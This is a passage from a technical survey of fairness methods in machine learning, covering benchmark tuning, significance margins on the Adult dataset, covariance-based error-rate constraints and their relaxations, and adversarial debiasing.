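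This selection should be made on validation data, which is used for neither training nor the final test. Picking the best of many settings by their test results favours settings that scored well by chance. Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, first tuned each model by cross-validation with the fairness strength at zero, then varied the strength from 0 to 1. That keeps the base model fixed, though settings that suit an unconstrained classifier may not suit a strongly constrained one. However, their tables of the most accurate fair classifiers report figures from the repetition with the highest test accuracy, which favours methods whose results vary more between repetitions.

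Unequal tuning can distort a comparison. Schelter and colleagues inspected the code of an earlier benchmark by Friedler and colleagues, which had found that accuracy and fairness varied widely from split to split. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness methods but not the baseline classifiers that the pre-processing and post-processing methods rely on, and had chosen settings by their results on the test set. Schelter and colleagues ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people, with and without tuning the baselines. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness gaps vary less.

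They conclude that the variability in earlier studies was "often an artifact" of missing tuning, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. They could not reproduce the earlier results directly, and they tested tuning on one small dataset, with only 200 people in each test set. In their results section, they say only "might be". Still, the experiment is a good reason to put equal effort into tuning every model in a comparison. *FFB* (2023), a later benchmark, also attributes diverging results to inconsistent data preparation and splits.

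### The decision threshold

At a threshold near 0 almost everyone gets a positive prediction, and at a threshold near 1 almost nobody does, so the gap between women's and men's positive prediction rates shrinks toward zero at both ends. A method that only lowers everyone's score can therefore seem to make a classifier fairer at a fixed threshold.

In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) varied the threshold of a logistic regression on Adult from 0.01 to 0.99 and tracked the gaps between men and women. (Their benchmark shares the name FairPrep with a different tool.) The gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds fluctuated considerably, especially at middle thresholds. They repeated the test after reweighing, which gives more weight to records whose combination of sex and income is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. The gap in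 positive predictions then stayed closer to zero across the range, but the equalized odds gap still fluctuated. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, stayed about the same. The test set was 15% of the data and included about 265 high-earning women, so some of the fluctuation may be chance.

A comparison can deal with this by fixing a rule for the threshold. Jones and colleagues used two rules, a threshold of 0.5 and the threshold that gives about 20% of people a positive prediction. The second suits a lender with a set number of loans to make, and it stops a method from narrowing the gap by approving fewer people.

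Oldfield and colleagues also measured the gap in the labels before training any classifier on them. Reweighing removed the gap entirely without changing any labels. Learned fair representations cut the number of positive labels in Adult from 11,687 to 4,664. The paper's text describes the method as often removing all positive labels, but the paper's table contradicts this. If a method rewrites labels, the final test must still use the original ones, because a test on the rewritten labels would measure agreement with the method's edits.

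### Reducing a curve to one number

Trade-off curves often cross, which makes them hard to rank. A hypervolume score reduces each curve to an area. Sakata and Fukuchi rescale accuracy and the gap in positive predictions to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values across all methods and runs. They then draw a rectangle from each point on the curve to the worst corner, where accuracy is lowest and the gap is largest. The score is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

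Suppose that accuracies across all methods run from 80% to 85% and gaps from 0 to 20 points. One method has three points on its curve:

| Accuracy | Gap | Rescaled accuracy | Rescaled gap | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0 points | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| 84% | 5 points | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| 85% | 20 points | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

The score is 0.70. Without the middle point it would be 0.40, so good compromises between accuracy and the gap can raise a method's score a lot. The most accurate point adds nothing because its gap is the largest. To make such points count, Sakata and Fukuchi move the worst corner outwards by 1/(N − 1) in each direction, where N is the largest number of points on any curve. This shift, which is one ninth for ten points, allows scores above 1.

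On Adult, Sakata and Fukuchi's method scored an average of 0.801 over five runs. FairBayes, which sets group-specific thresholds, averaged 0.785, and three other methods averaged between 0.649 and 0.755. Sakata and Fukuchi say that their method beats FairBayes "consistently" because all three quartiles of the run-by-run differences are positive (0.020, 0.024 and 0.031). With five runs, these quartiles are the second, third and fourth smallest differences. The average difference is only 0.016, lower than all three, so FairBayes must have won the remaining low run by at least 0.027. The new method therefore won four of the five runs, which is weak evidence of a real advantage.

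Sakata and Fukuchi also tuned the methods by different criteria. They chose the versions of their own method and FairBayes that had the highest hypervolume on validation data, but for at least two of the other methods they chose the version with the lowest training objective on that data. Because the methods are ranked by hypervolume, some of the lead may come from this difference in tuning.

A hypervolume score also depends on which methods are compared, since one very bad result stretches the scale for all of them. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. The area includes fairness gaps that nobody would permit. Here it也covers only demographic parity, so a method can score high and still have very unequal error rates. Moving the worst corner did not change the ranking on Adult, which answers one common objection to the measure.

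Jones and colleagues propose a different single score, "fair efficiency". It averages performance and fairness separately over all thresholds and strengths, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. A method that works well only within a narrow range of its strength setting gets a poor score, even if that range is all a user needs. Hypervolume avoids this as long as the researcher samples the useful range. A paper that reports either score should also show the curve, because a developer has to choose a point on it.

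### How much of a difference is chance

Even a perfectly run comparison rests on a limited number of people. If a classifier has an error rate r on n people, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For the unconstrained classifier's FNR among the 590 high-earning women in the official test set, this gives

1.96 × √(0.449 × 0.551 / 590) = 4.0 points

For a gap between two groups, one squares the two margins, adds them and takes the square root. The men's FNR has a margin of 1.7 points, so the margin of the FNR gap is √(4.0² + 1.7²), or about 4.3 points. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

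| Measure | Value | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | ±0.5 points |
| Gap in positive predictions | 17.2 points | ±1.1 points |
| FPR gap | 6.7 points | ±0.8 points |
| FNR gap | 8.2 points | ±4.3 points |

The FNR gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3.9 to 12.5 points. It is the least certain of the four because it depends on so few women, yet it is the natural measure for lending. Even if a classifier had exactly equal FNRs in the population, its measured gap on this test set would average about 1.8 points, so nobody can confirm on the official split that a method keeps the gap below two points. Besse and colleagues recommend confidence intervals around fairness measures for this reason, but many papers give none.

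Several published differences are smaller than these margins. The two baselines in *Learning to Ignore*, with and without sex as a feature, have true positive rate gaps of 6.9 and 7.4 points, a difference too small to be evidence that removing sex matters. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the final 0.4-point reduction in the gap in positive predictions is also within the margin of error, but the accompanying 3.5-point loss of accuracy is far too large to be due to chance in the test sample.

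These margins apply to one classifier at a time. If two papers test on entirely different people, the margin for the difference between their FNR gaps is larger, about 6.1 points. It is usually smaller when two methods are tested on the same people, because most predictions are the same and only those that differ affect the comparison. Suppose a new method finds 20 high-earning women whom the old one missed, and misses 10 whom the old one found. The women's FNR falls by 1.7 points, but the margin is 1.8, so even this paired comparison can't rule out chance.

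Chance also enters through training, since a different random seed or training sample produces a different classifier. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) illustrates this with 100 models that agree completely about one person but not about another, and argues for judging the whole distribution of possible models. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise but not the noise from the test sample, because 50 seeds on the official split still use the same 590 women.

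Repeated splits bring in other women, but the splits draw on the same records, so their results are not independent. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) used ten random splits and a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of results tends to be higher than another. The test treats the ten results as independent, so it can make a difference look more certain than it is.

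A larger test set helps more. Jones and colleagues trained on only 20% of Adult and tested on the other 80%, which includes about 1,400 high-earning women. This reduces the margin of the FNR gap to about 2.8 points, but leaves the classifiers less data to learn from. Ten-fold cross-validation avoids this tradeoff by training ten times on 90% of the records and testing each time on the remaining 10%, so every person is tested once. With all of Adult's roughly 1,770 high-earning women, the margin is about 2.5 points, and reducing it to two points would require nearly 2,800.

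## Limiting error-rate gaps with a covariance constraint

Training a logistic regression means searching for the weights with the smallest loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the true labels. The direct way to equalize false positive rates would be to keep this search and forbid all weights that leave too large a gap:

minimize L(θ) subject to −ε ≤ FPR(women) − FPR(men) ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, θ contains the weights and the constant, and ε is the largest gap allowed. Zafar and colleagues start from this problem and replace the gap with a covariance, which solvers can handle more easily.

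### Why error rates make a difficult constraint

The loss of a logistic regression is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and a solver can find the best weights by repeatedly reducing the loss. With a constraint added, the problem stays this easy only if the permitted weights form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted.

The classifiers that satisfy an equal-error-rate constraint do not form a convex set. The constraint holds when a classifier's constant term is so low that nobody gets a positive prediction, and also when it is so high that everybody does. Averaging these two constants can give back the unconstrained classifier on Adult, which violates the constraint.

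Error rates also change in jumps. A tiny shift of the boundary between the two classes usually changes nobody's predicted class, so the gap stays the same and gives the solver no information about which direction would reduce it.

### Measuring mistakes by their distance from the boundary

A person's distance from the decision boundary changes smoothly as the classifier's parameters θ change, but the number of errors does not. Let d(x) = θ · x, where x has an extra entry of 1 for the constant term. The decision boundary is where d(x) equals zero. People with a positive d(x) get a positive prediction, and the size of d(x) indicates how far they are from the boundary. If y is +1 for high earners and −1 for low earners, y · d(x) is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong.

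Zafar and colleagues use this to define a function g that keeps the distances of the mistakes and sets everything else to zero. It has three versions:

- All errors: g = min(0, y · d(x))
- False positives: g = min(0, (1 − y)/2 · y · d(x))
- False negatives: g = min(0, (1 + y)/2 · y · d(x))

The factor (1 − y)/2 is 1 for low earners and 0 for high earners, and (1 + y)/2 is the reverse. A low earner with d(x) = 2 is a false positive, for whom the three versions of g are −2, −2 and 0. For a high earner with d(x) = −0.5, they are −0.5, 0 and −0.5. For anyone the classifier labels correctly, all three are zero.

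Now let z be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let z̄ be its average, which is the share of men. The covariance between sex and g is

Cov(z, g) = average of (z − z̄)(g − ḡ) = average of (z − z̄) · g

The term with ḡ, the average of g, is zero because z − z̄ averages to zero. The constraint on the gap then becomes −c ≤ Cov(z, g) ≤ c, where the developer chooses the limit c. To limit both the FPR and FNR gaps, the developer adds one such constraint for each. Zafar and colleagues offer no version for the false discovery or false omission rate, which they found too hard to compute with.

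Because z has only two values, the sum over all N people splits into a sum over the N₀ women and a sum over the N₁ men:

N · Cov(z, g) = −(N₁/N) · Σ g over women + (N₀/N) · Σ g over men

A little rearranging shows what the constraint really limits:

Cov(z, g) = (N₀N₁/N²) × (men's average g − women's average g)

On Adult the factor in front is about 0.22. Each group's average g depends on both the number of mistakes and their distance from the decision boundary, while its error rate depends only on the number. Most of the method's weaknesses come from this difference.

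### Solving the constrained problem

For a linear boundary, g is the smaller of zero and a linear function of θ, so it is concave, although Zafar and colleagues call it convex. Despite this error, the constraint is still a difference of convex functions, because the women's sum enters with a minus sign and the men's with a plus sign, making one term convex and the other concave.

Problems of this kind are called convex-concave programs, and Zafar and colleagues use a heuristic solver for them. The solver starts from some set of weights and replaces the concave part of each constraint with its tangent at that point. This gives a convex problem, which it can solve exactly. It then draws new tangents at the solution and repeats until the weights settle. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so weights that satisfy the simplified constraint also satisfy the original one. But the simplified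 constraint excludes some weights that the original allows, and the final classifier can depend on the starting point and is not guaranteed to be the best one allowed.

A value such as c = 0.01 means little by itself, so Zafar and colleagues set the limit relative to the unconstrained classifier. They train that classifier first, compute its covariance c*, and set

c = m × c*, with m between 0 and 1

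Setting m = 1 still allows the unconstrained classifier, and setting m = 0 forces the covariance to be zero. Training at several values of m gives a trade-off curve.

### Results on artificial data and COMPAS

The 2017 paper that introduced the method reports results on three artificial datasets and on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, but not on Adult. All results use logistic regression and are averaged over five random splits into equal halves for training and testing. Each artificial dataset has 10,000 people with two features, and each combination of group and true class has 2,500 people. In the table, a positive gap means the rate is higher in group 0.

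| Dataset | Constraint on | Accuracy | FPR gap in points | FNR gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | Nothing | 85% | 19 | 0 |
| Setting 1 | FPR | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| Setting 2 | Nothing | 78% | −16 | 19 |
| Setting 2 | FPR, FNR or both | 75% | −1 | 1 |
| Setting 3 | Nothing | 80% | 25 | 14 |
| Setting 3 | FPR | 77% | 0 | 19 |
| Setting 3 | FNR | 77% | 55 | 4 |
| Setting 3 | Both | 69% | −1 | 6 |

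In setting 1, the constraint rotates the decision boundary. This moves some wrongly accepted people in group 0 to the negative class, which removes false positives, but it also moves some rightly rejected people in group 1 to the positive class. The error rates therefore become more equal partly because the classifier makes more mistakes about group 1, which had been better off.

Settings 2 and 3 differ in the signs of the gaps. In setting 2, group 1 has more false positives and group 0 more false negatives, because the classifier predicts positive too often for group 1 and too rarely for group 0. One correction fixes both errors and lowers accuracy by three points. In setting 3, group 0 has more errors of both kinds because its members are harder to classify. Predicting positive more often for group 0 reduces its false negatives but adds false positives, which widens the FPR gap from 25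 to 55 points. Constraining both rates avoids this but lowers accuracy by 11 points.

Adult resembles setting 2 in that the unconstrained classifier has a higher FPR for men and a higher FNR for women, so constraining one rate may also narrow the gap in the other. But half of each artificial group belongs to the positive class, while Adult's base rates are lower and differ between men and women.

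Zafar and colleagues also tested a version that uses group membership as a feature, and compared it with group-specific thresholds. Both were usually more accurate than the version without group membership. In setting 2, for example, they reached 79% to 80% accuracy, compared with 75%. Zafar and colleagues conclude that their method performs as well as the thresholds when it has the same information. This is too generous to their method in setting 3 with both constraints. There it was more accurate than the thresholds (77% compared with 67%), but it left an FPR gap of 14 points, compared with 2 for the thresholds.

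The COMPAS test covers 5,278 black and white defendants. The classifiers used race as a feature, so they do not avoid disparate treatment. Without a constraint, accuracy was 66.8%. The FPR was 35% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and the FNRs were 31% and 61%. Constraining both rates lowered accuracy only to 66.1%, but gaps of 3 points in FPR and −11 points in FNR remained. Group-specific thresholds reduced both gaps to 1 point but lowered accuracy to 64.5%.

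Zafar and colleagues suggest that 2,639 training records were too few to estimate the covariance reliably. They also tested a crude baseline, which retrains the classifier with increasingly large penalties for mistakes about the disadvantaged group. It did badly on the artificial data, with an accuracy as low as 38%. On COMPAS, however, it reached 66.0% with gaps of 1 and −9 points. This is about as good as the covariance constraint, which makes the constraint look less necessary on these data.

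### What the constraint does on Adult

The same researchers did use Adult in a companion paper on disparate impact, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*. Its constraint is simpler:

−c ≤ average of (z − z̄) · d(x) ≤ c

The covariance includes everyone's distance from the decision boundary, without taking a minimum or using the true class. It is linear in θ, so the problem stays convex and ordinary solvers find the best solution. No other linear classifier can then have both a lower loss and a smaller covariance on the training data.

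The experiment used the 45,222 complete records, split five times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and measured the ratio between the groups' positive prediction rates. As the covariance limit fell to zero, the ratio on the training data rose to 1. The paper plots the accuracies but does not tabulate them. On Adult, the constrained classifiers did slightly better than a logistic regression with a fairness penalty. That regression also requires each person's sex at prediction time. Resampling the training records never brought the ratio up to 0.8. The constraint moved some men to the negative class and some women to the positive class.

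Zafar and colleagues also turned the problem around in the companion paper and minimized the covariance subject to a limit on the loss:

L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

where θ* stands for the unconstrained weights and γ for the extra loss that the user will accept. This suits an employer who has to show that a practice has the least disparate impact compatible with a business need. One can also set the limit person by person, for instance to ensure that no man who had a positive prediction loses it. On Adult this version gave more positive predictions to both sexes, and it was less accurate at the same ratio. Zafar and colleagues could not extend the reversed problem to disparate mistreatment, because the standard convex-concave solvers don't support it.

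The figures on Adult for the error-rate constraint come from other researchers. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, used the constraint as a reference method for equal opportunity. A plain logistic regression had an accuracy of 85.1% and a gap of 9.2 points between women's and men's true positive rates. With the constraint, the accuracy was 85.0% and the gap was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance on a test set of about 15,000 records.

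That is a very good result for a loss of a tenth of a point of accuracy, but the solver failed to converge in four of the ten repeats. If it failed on the more difficult splits, the average over the other six overstates how well the method works. A developer who trains only once also runs a substantial risk of getting no usable classifier. The comparison covers only equal opportunity, so it doesn't show what happened to the gap in false positives.

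### How the proxy can fail

Suppose a classifier is applied to ten low-earning women and ten low-earning men. It wrongly gives a positive prediction to one woman, at distance 4 from the boundary, and to four men, each at distance 1. The values of g add up to −4 in both groups, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies even the strictest limit. But the FPR is 10% for the women and 40% for the men.

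A classifier can also have equal false positive rates but nonzero covariance. If each group has one false positive, the woman at distance 4 and the man at distance 1, both FPRs are 10%. The covariance is 0.25 × (−0.1 + 0.4) = 0.075, so a strict limit would forbid this classifier. Zafar and colleagues state that equal error rates bring the covariance close to zero, but this is true only if the mistakes are about equally far from the boundary in both groups. In the later journal version, *Fairness Constraints* (2019), Zafar, Valera and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not imply equal rates, which is why they call it a proxy.

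The distances also have no fixed scale. Halving all the weights and the constant halves every d(x) and the covariance, but changes no predictions. A classifier can therefore meet the limit at m = 0.5 partly by producing less confident scores. The loss discourages this, since underconfident scores fit the labels worse, but doesn't rule it out. Setting m = 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily halve the gap.

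Unequal base rates cause a separate problem, which is serious on Adult. The formula printed in 2017 averages g over everyone in a group. For false positives, that includes the high earners, whose g is always zero, so a group's average depends on how many low earners it has. Suppose that the mistakes are equally far from the boundary in both groups, and let p be the base rate. Zero covariance then requires

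(1 − p) × FPR to be the same for women and men

On the Adult test set, 89.1% of women and 70.0% of men are low earners. For false positives to make up the same share of each group, the men's false positive rate would have to be 1.27 times the women's.

The skew is much larger for false negatives. Zero covariance requires p × FNR to be the same for women and men. Their base rates are 10.9% and 30.0%, so the women's FNR would have to be 2.75 times the men's. The unconstrained classifier's ratio is only 1.22. Its false negatives make up 4.9% of all women and 11.0% of all men, so by the printed formula it treats men worse. Reducing the covariance would mean missing more high-earning women or fewer high-earning men, which widens the gap the constraint is supposed to close. This flaw could not show up in the artificial datasets because their base rates were equal.

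The 2019 journal version corrects the formula by averaging over only low earners when constraining the FPR and only high earners when constraining the FNR. Zafar and colleagues say that with unequal base rates the earlier formula "would not fully remove disparate mistreatment", which understates its effect on Adult's FNR. The 2019 formula is therefore the better one to use when implementing the method from the 2017 paper.

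The software that Quadrianto and colleagues used may already have included the correction, since the printed formula could hardly have reduced the gap to 1.8 points. The COMPAS results are less clear. About 52% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so under the printed formula the FNR for white defendants should be about 1.34 times the FNR for black defendants. Rates of 47% and 35%, for instance, would leave a gap of 12 points, close to the 11 points that remained. But white defendants already had the higher FNR before the constraint was applied, so a similar gap could have remained if the constraint had only partly worked for some other reason.

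### Constraints that are too relaxed

Researchers call a constraint like the covariance a relaxation because it replaces a hard condition with a more manageable one. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examine how closely several relaxations follow the real gap in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. They work mainly with demographic parity and extend the argument to equal opportunity by looking only at people in the positive class.

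They object that two classifiers can satisfy the companion paper's linear constraint equally well and still have very different gaps in positive predictions. Adding the same number b to everyone's d(x) adds b times the average of z − z̄ to the covariance, and that average is zero. Moving the threshold therefore leaves the covariance unchanged, but it changes the gap in positive predictions.

The version with min(0, ·) does respond to such a shift. Lohaus and colleagues compared it with the linear version on a small artificial dataset with two features, where they could plot the true gap and its substitutes for every slope and position of a straight boundary. The min version followed the true gap more closely than the linear one, but it was still a poor match for any boundary that put people in both classes.

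Flexible models make the problem worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers with curved boundaries on 1,000 Adult records, varying the covariance limit and the regularization, which penalizes complicated boundaries. With strong regularization, a tighter limit narrowed the gap in positive predictions. With weak regularization, it had no effect. Their explanation is that a flexible model can bring the covariance within the limit by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, while leaving almost all predictions unchanged. They tested the linear constraint, so their result is only indirect evidence about the error-rate constraint. But the example of the woman at distance 4 who offsets four men shows that a few large scores can also satisfy the error-rate constraint.

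### Proposed repairs

Lohaus and colleagues propose a method called SearchFair, which uses a relaxation to steer the training but checks the result against the true gap. It minimizes

L(f) + λ · R(f) + β · Ω(f)

where f is the classifier, R a convex stand-in for the gap, Ω the regularization, and λ and β their weights. R keeps its sign, so a larger λ moves the classifier from favouring one group towards favouring the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously as λ grows. If it favours men at λ = 0 and women at λ = 1, it must be zero somewhere in between. SearchFair finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval, ten times in their experiments, and computes the actual gap at each step.

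The proof guarantees that a classifier without a gap exists, but not that it is accurate. On Adult, SearchFair achieved demographic parity by predicting the lower class for practically everyone. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, list these results next to those of their own method:

| Method on Adult | Gap in positive predictions | Error | Gap in true positive rates | Error |
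|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 19 points | 17% | 18 points | 17% |
| Linear covariance constraint | 20 points | 18% | 9 points | 20% |
| SearchFair | 0 points | 24% | 5 points | 20% |
| Method of Padh and colleagues | 9 points | 18% | 5 points | 18% |
| Lower class for everyone | 0 points | 24% | 0 points | 24% |

Each pair of columns comes from classifiers trained for that criterion. The linear constraint did not reduce the gap in positive predictions, although in the companion paper zero covariance coincided with equal rates. The type of model probably explains much of the difference. The companion result was for linear boundaries and measured on training data. Lohaus and colleagues also report reasonable gaps on Adult for their linear models, but larger gaps for their models with curved boundaries.

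A classifier can get near parity on Adult without giving up on prediction. Zhao and Gordon's network did so with an error of under 17%. SearchFair's 24% error results from requiring a gap of exactly zero with this particular relaxation and family of models. SearchFair did better on equal opportunity, cutting the gap from 18 points to 5 while losing three points of accuracy.

Padh and colleagues instead change the relaxation itself. They replace the count of positive predictions with

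tanh(3 × max(0, d(x)))

Tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, so a person on the positive side counts as roughly one person, however far from the boundary. In the example with ten women and ten men, the woman at distance 4 contributes 1.00 and the four men at distance 1 contribute 0.995 each. The estimated FPRs are 10.0% and 39.8%, almost exactly the true values, so the false balance disappears. People very close to the boundary still count for less than they should, with a contribution of only 0.29 at distance 0.1.

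A number larger than 3 would bring the estimate closer to a true count, but it would also bring back the flat stretches that give a solver no direction. Padh and colleagues chose 3 by trial. Their optimization problem is not convex, so they have no guarantee of finding the best solution. They also add part of the ordinary loss to the fairness term to keep training from settling on a constant prediction. The advantage of the method is that it works with any model trained by following gradients, including neural networks.

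For equal opportunity on Adult, their method has the same 5-point gap as SearchFair, and its error is two points lower. This doesn't yet show that the tanh relaxation is better. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers, while SearchFair's figures come from the earlier paper's kernel models, so some of the advantage may come from the network. Both gaps also vary by about 3 points between runs.

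Using predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 1, also stops extreme distances from dominating. In *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) take the covariance between group membership and probability, and condition it on the true class for equalized odds. The result is exact if decisions are made at random according to these probabilities, so that a person with a probability of 0.4 has a 40% chance of a positive decision. Few lenders would do this, and Buyl and De Bie acknowledge that the gap can return with a fixed threshold. Suppose all ten low-earning women have a probability of 0.4, while four of the ten low-earning men have a probability of 1 and the other six have 0. Both groups average 0.4, but at a threshold of 0.5 the FPR is 0% for the women and 40% for the men.

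*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) reformulates the fairness requirement instead of relaxing the error count. A rule that one group's rate must be at least 80% of another's, for example, is generally not convex. The method instead sets lower and upper limits on each group's rate, which gives linear constraints, and solves these simpler problems as steps towards solving the original one. Padh and colleagues note that the method depends on estimated probabilities, so its guarantees are only as good as those estimates.

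A developer who stays with the covariance constraint can avoid the largest unexpected gaps by choosing m according to the actual gap on validation data. Lohaus and colleagues found that selecting settings this way tends to make the older constraints fairer. They still advise against it, because it becomes unclear whether the constraint or the choice of regularization closed the gap. This objection is sound when comparing methods, but it matters much less to a developer who needs one classifier with a small gap and has enough validation data to measure it.

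## Training the classifier against an adversary

A classifier can satisfy a covariance constraint and still have a large gap in error rates. Adversarial debiasing replaces the constraint's fixed formula with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict each person's sex from the first model's output. If its predictions are better than chance, the output still contains information about sex, and training changes the first model to remove it. Zhang and colleagues published full confusion matrices for their version, so readers can trace whose predictions it changed on Adult.

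### What the adversary sees

The first model, called the predictor, computes a score ŷ from a person's features. Training adjusts its weights W to reduce a loss L_P, which is small when the scores match the true classes. The adversary predicts the person's sex from ŷ. It has its own weights U and a loss L_A, which is small when its predictions are accurate. It receives the score instead of the yes-or-no classification because the classification changes only in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

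What else the adversary sees determines which criterion the method enforces:

- For demographic parity it sees only the score, so any difference between women's and men's scores improves its guesses.
- For equalized odds it sees the score and the true class. It can then use the fact that most high earners are men, and the score helps only if it differs between women and men of the same class.
- For equal opportunity it sees the score but trains only on high earners.

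### One training step

Both models change at every step. The adversary's weights move so as to reduce L_A. The predictor's weights move in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h g − α · h

Here g is the gradient of the predictor's loss L_P, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight in W, and h is the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A with respect to the same weights. Moving against g makes the predictor more accurate, while moving along h makes the adversary's guesses worse. The strength α sets how much the second aim counts. The middle term is the projection of g onto h, the part of g that lies along h:

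proj_h g = (g · h / h · h) × h

Suppose that the predictor has just two weights, with g = (3, −1), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. For a small step, each loss changes in proportion to the product of its gradient and the step:

| Direction of the update | Step | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | (−3, 1) | −10 | −3 |
| Without the projection | (−2, 1) | −7 | −2 |
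| With the projection | (1, 1) | +2 | +1 |

Without the projection, the adversary's loss falls, so the step makes the score reveal more about sex despite the term meant to prevent this. Only an α above 3 would reverse the effect. With the projection, the adversary's loss changes by α × (h · h), which is never negative, whatever g is. In this example, the predictor's own loss rises as a result.

The projection also removes useful parts of a step. If g were (−3, −1), an ordinary accuracy step would already make the adversary's guesses worse, but the formula would remove the part that does so. Padh and colleagues avoid both problems in their method, which has no adversary, by looking for a direction that improves every objective. In the earlier example, the step (1, 4) would lower the predictor's loss by 1 and raise the adversary's by 1. No such direction exists once one objective can improve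 only by worsening the other.

### Plain gradient reversal

Leaving out the projection gives an older and simpler method, gradient reversal, in which the predictor moves against g − λh for some fixed strength λ. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Adult. The adversary takes a hidden layer as input, meaning the intermediate numbers a neural network computes before its output. On the way back through the network, the training procedure multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ, so the same calculation improves the adversary and makes the hidden layer less useful to it. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (Raff and Sylvester, 2018) recommends the technique because it is easy to add to an existing network and has one setting, which they found had little effect on the results.

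*Ethical Adversaries* (2020) notes that reversed gradients do not guarantee that the network loses its information about the protected attribute, and can in the worst case lead to the opposite optimum. An adversary can have a high loss even when its input reveals the protected attribute. For example, an adversary that labels every woman a man and every man a woman has a very high loss, but its input reveals sex perfectly, since reversing its guesses would make them all correct. The projection doesn't prevent this, because the term −αh also raises the adversary's loss with no upper limit. Both methods therefore need an adversary that adapts quickly enough to correct such reversed guesses.

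*Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) gives some direct evidence that the projection helps. Celis and Keswani trained logistic regressions on Adult with and without it and tracked the ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates. With ordinary gradient descent and no projection, the ratio was high in the first steps and then dropped quickly. With an accelerated version of gradient descent, the ratio was high only when they used the projection. They also changed income labels in copies of Adult to strengthen the correlation between sex and income, which is 0.21 in the original. The projection still led to much better ratios, but on the three most strongly correlated copies, a public implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method put everyone in the lower income class.

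Beutel and colleagues focused more on the adversary's training data than on the update. Without an adversary, their network had an accuracy of 82.3% and gaps of 19.1 points in positive predictions, 10.8 in FPR and 5.9 in FNR. They then trained adversaries on different samples, repeating each experiment ten times. Training on high earners alone reduced the FNR gap most, and training on low earners alone reduced the FPR gap most.

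Samples with equal numbers of women and men gave much more stable results than samples with Adult's own mix of two men to every woman. They also narrowed the gaps more, but reduced accuracy more. A likely reason is that an adversary trained on the original mix does fairly well by always predicting "man", and so passes little useful information back to the classifier. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) deal with the imbalance by averaging the adversary's loss separately within each group.

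Even 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, noticeably narrowed the gaps in most cases. This matters to a lender who knows the sex of only a few applicants, because only the adversary needs that information during training.

### When chance-level guesses imply fairness

The proof that the method can work starts from the lowest loss an adversary could achieve without the score. The adversary's loss, L_A, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it assigns to a person's actual sex. One in three people in the Adult test set is a woman, so an adversary with no other information does best by assigning everyone a one-third probability of being a woman. Its loss is then 0.636, which is the entropy of sex, H(Z).

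If scores and sex are related, some scores are more common among women than among men, and an adversary can get its loss below 0.636 by raising its predicted probability that a person with one of those scores is a woman. So if even the best possible adversary cannot get below 0.636, the score is independent of sex, and the classifier satisfies demographic parity at every threshold.

The same argument applies to equalized odds, with a different starting value. An adversary given only the true class can reach 0.611 on the test set, because women make up 39% of the low earners but only 15% of the high earners. If the best adversary cannot improve on that when it is also given the score, the score is independent of sex within each class.

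It remains to show that training gets there. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a pair of models that settle at weights W* and U*. Let W₀ be predictor weights that give everyone the same score, and U₀ the best adversary weights that ignore the score. The adversary could have switched to U₀, so its loss is no higher than it would be there:

L_A(W*, U*) ≤ L_A(W*, U₀)

The predictor could have moved towards W₀, where no adversary can beat U₀, so the loss is also at least as high as it would be there:

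L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀)

U₀ does not use the score, so its loss is the same under W* and W₀. The upper and lower limits are therefore equal, and the score does not help the adversary.

Each step assumes that if a model could improve by moving to a distant point, it is already moving towards that point. That holds if L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues concede that most neural networks break these assumptions, but concavity is harder to satisfy than their footnote suggests. L_A cannot fall below zero, and a concave function that stays above zero over an unlimited range of weights must be constant. Concavity can therefore hold exactly only if the predictor's weights are confined to a limited region or have no effect on L_A. The theorem explains why a successful run ends in a fair classifier, but it gives little reason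 to expect a run to succeed.

The adversary must also be able to detect any remaining relationship between score and sex. If it can use only linear relationships, the proof rules out only a linear one.

### Getting it to train on Adult

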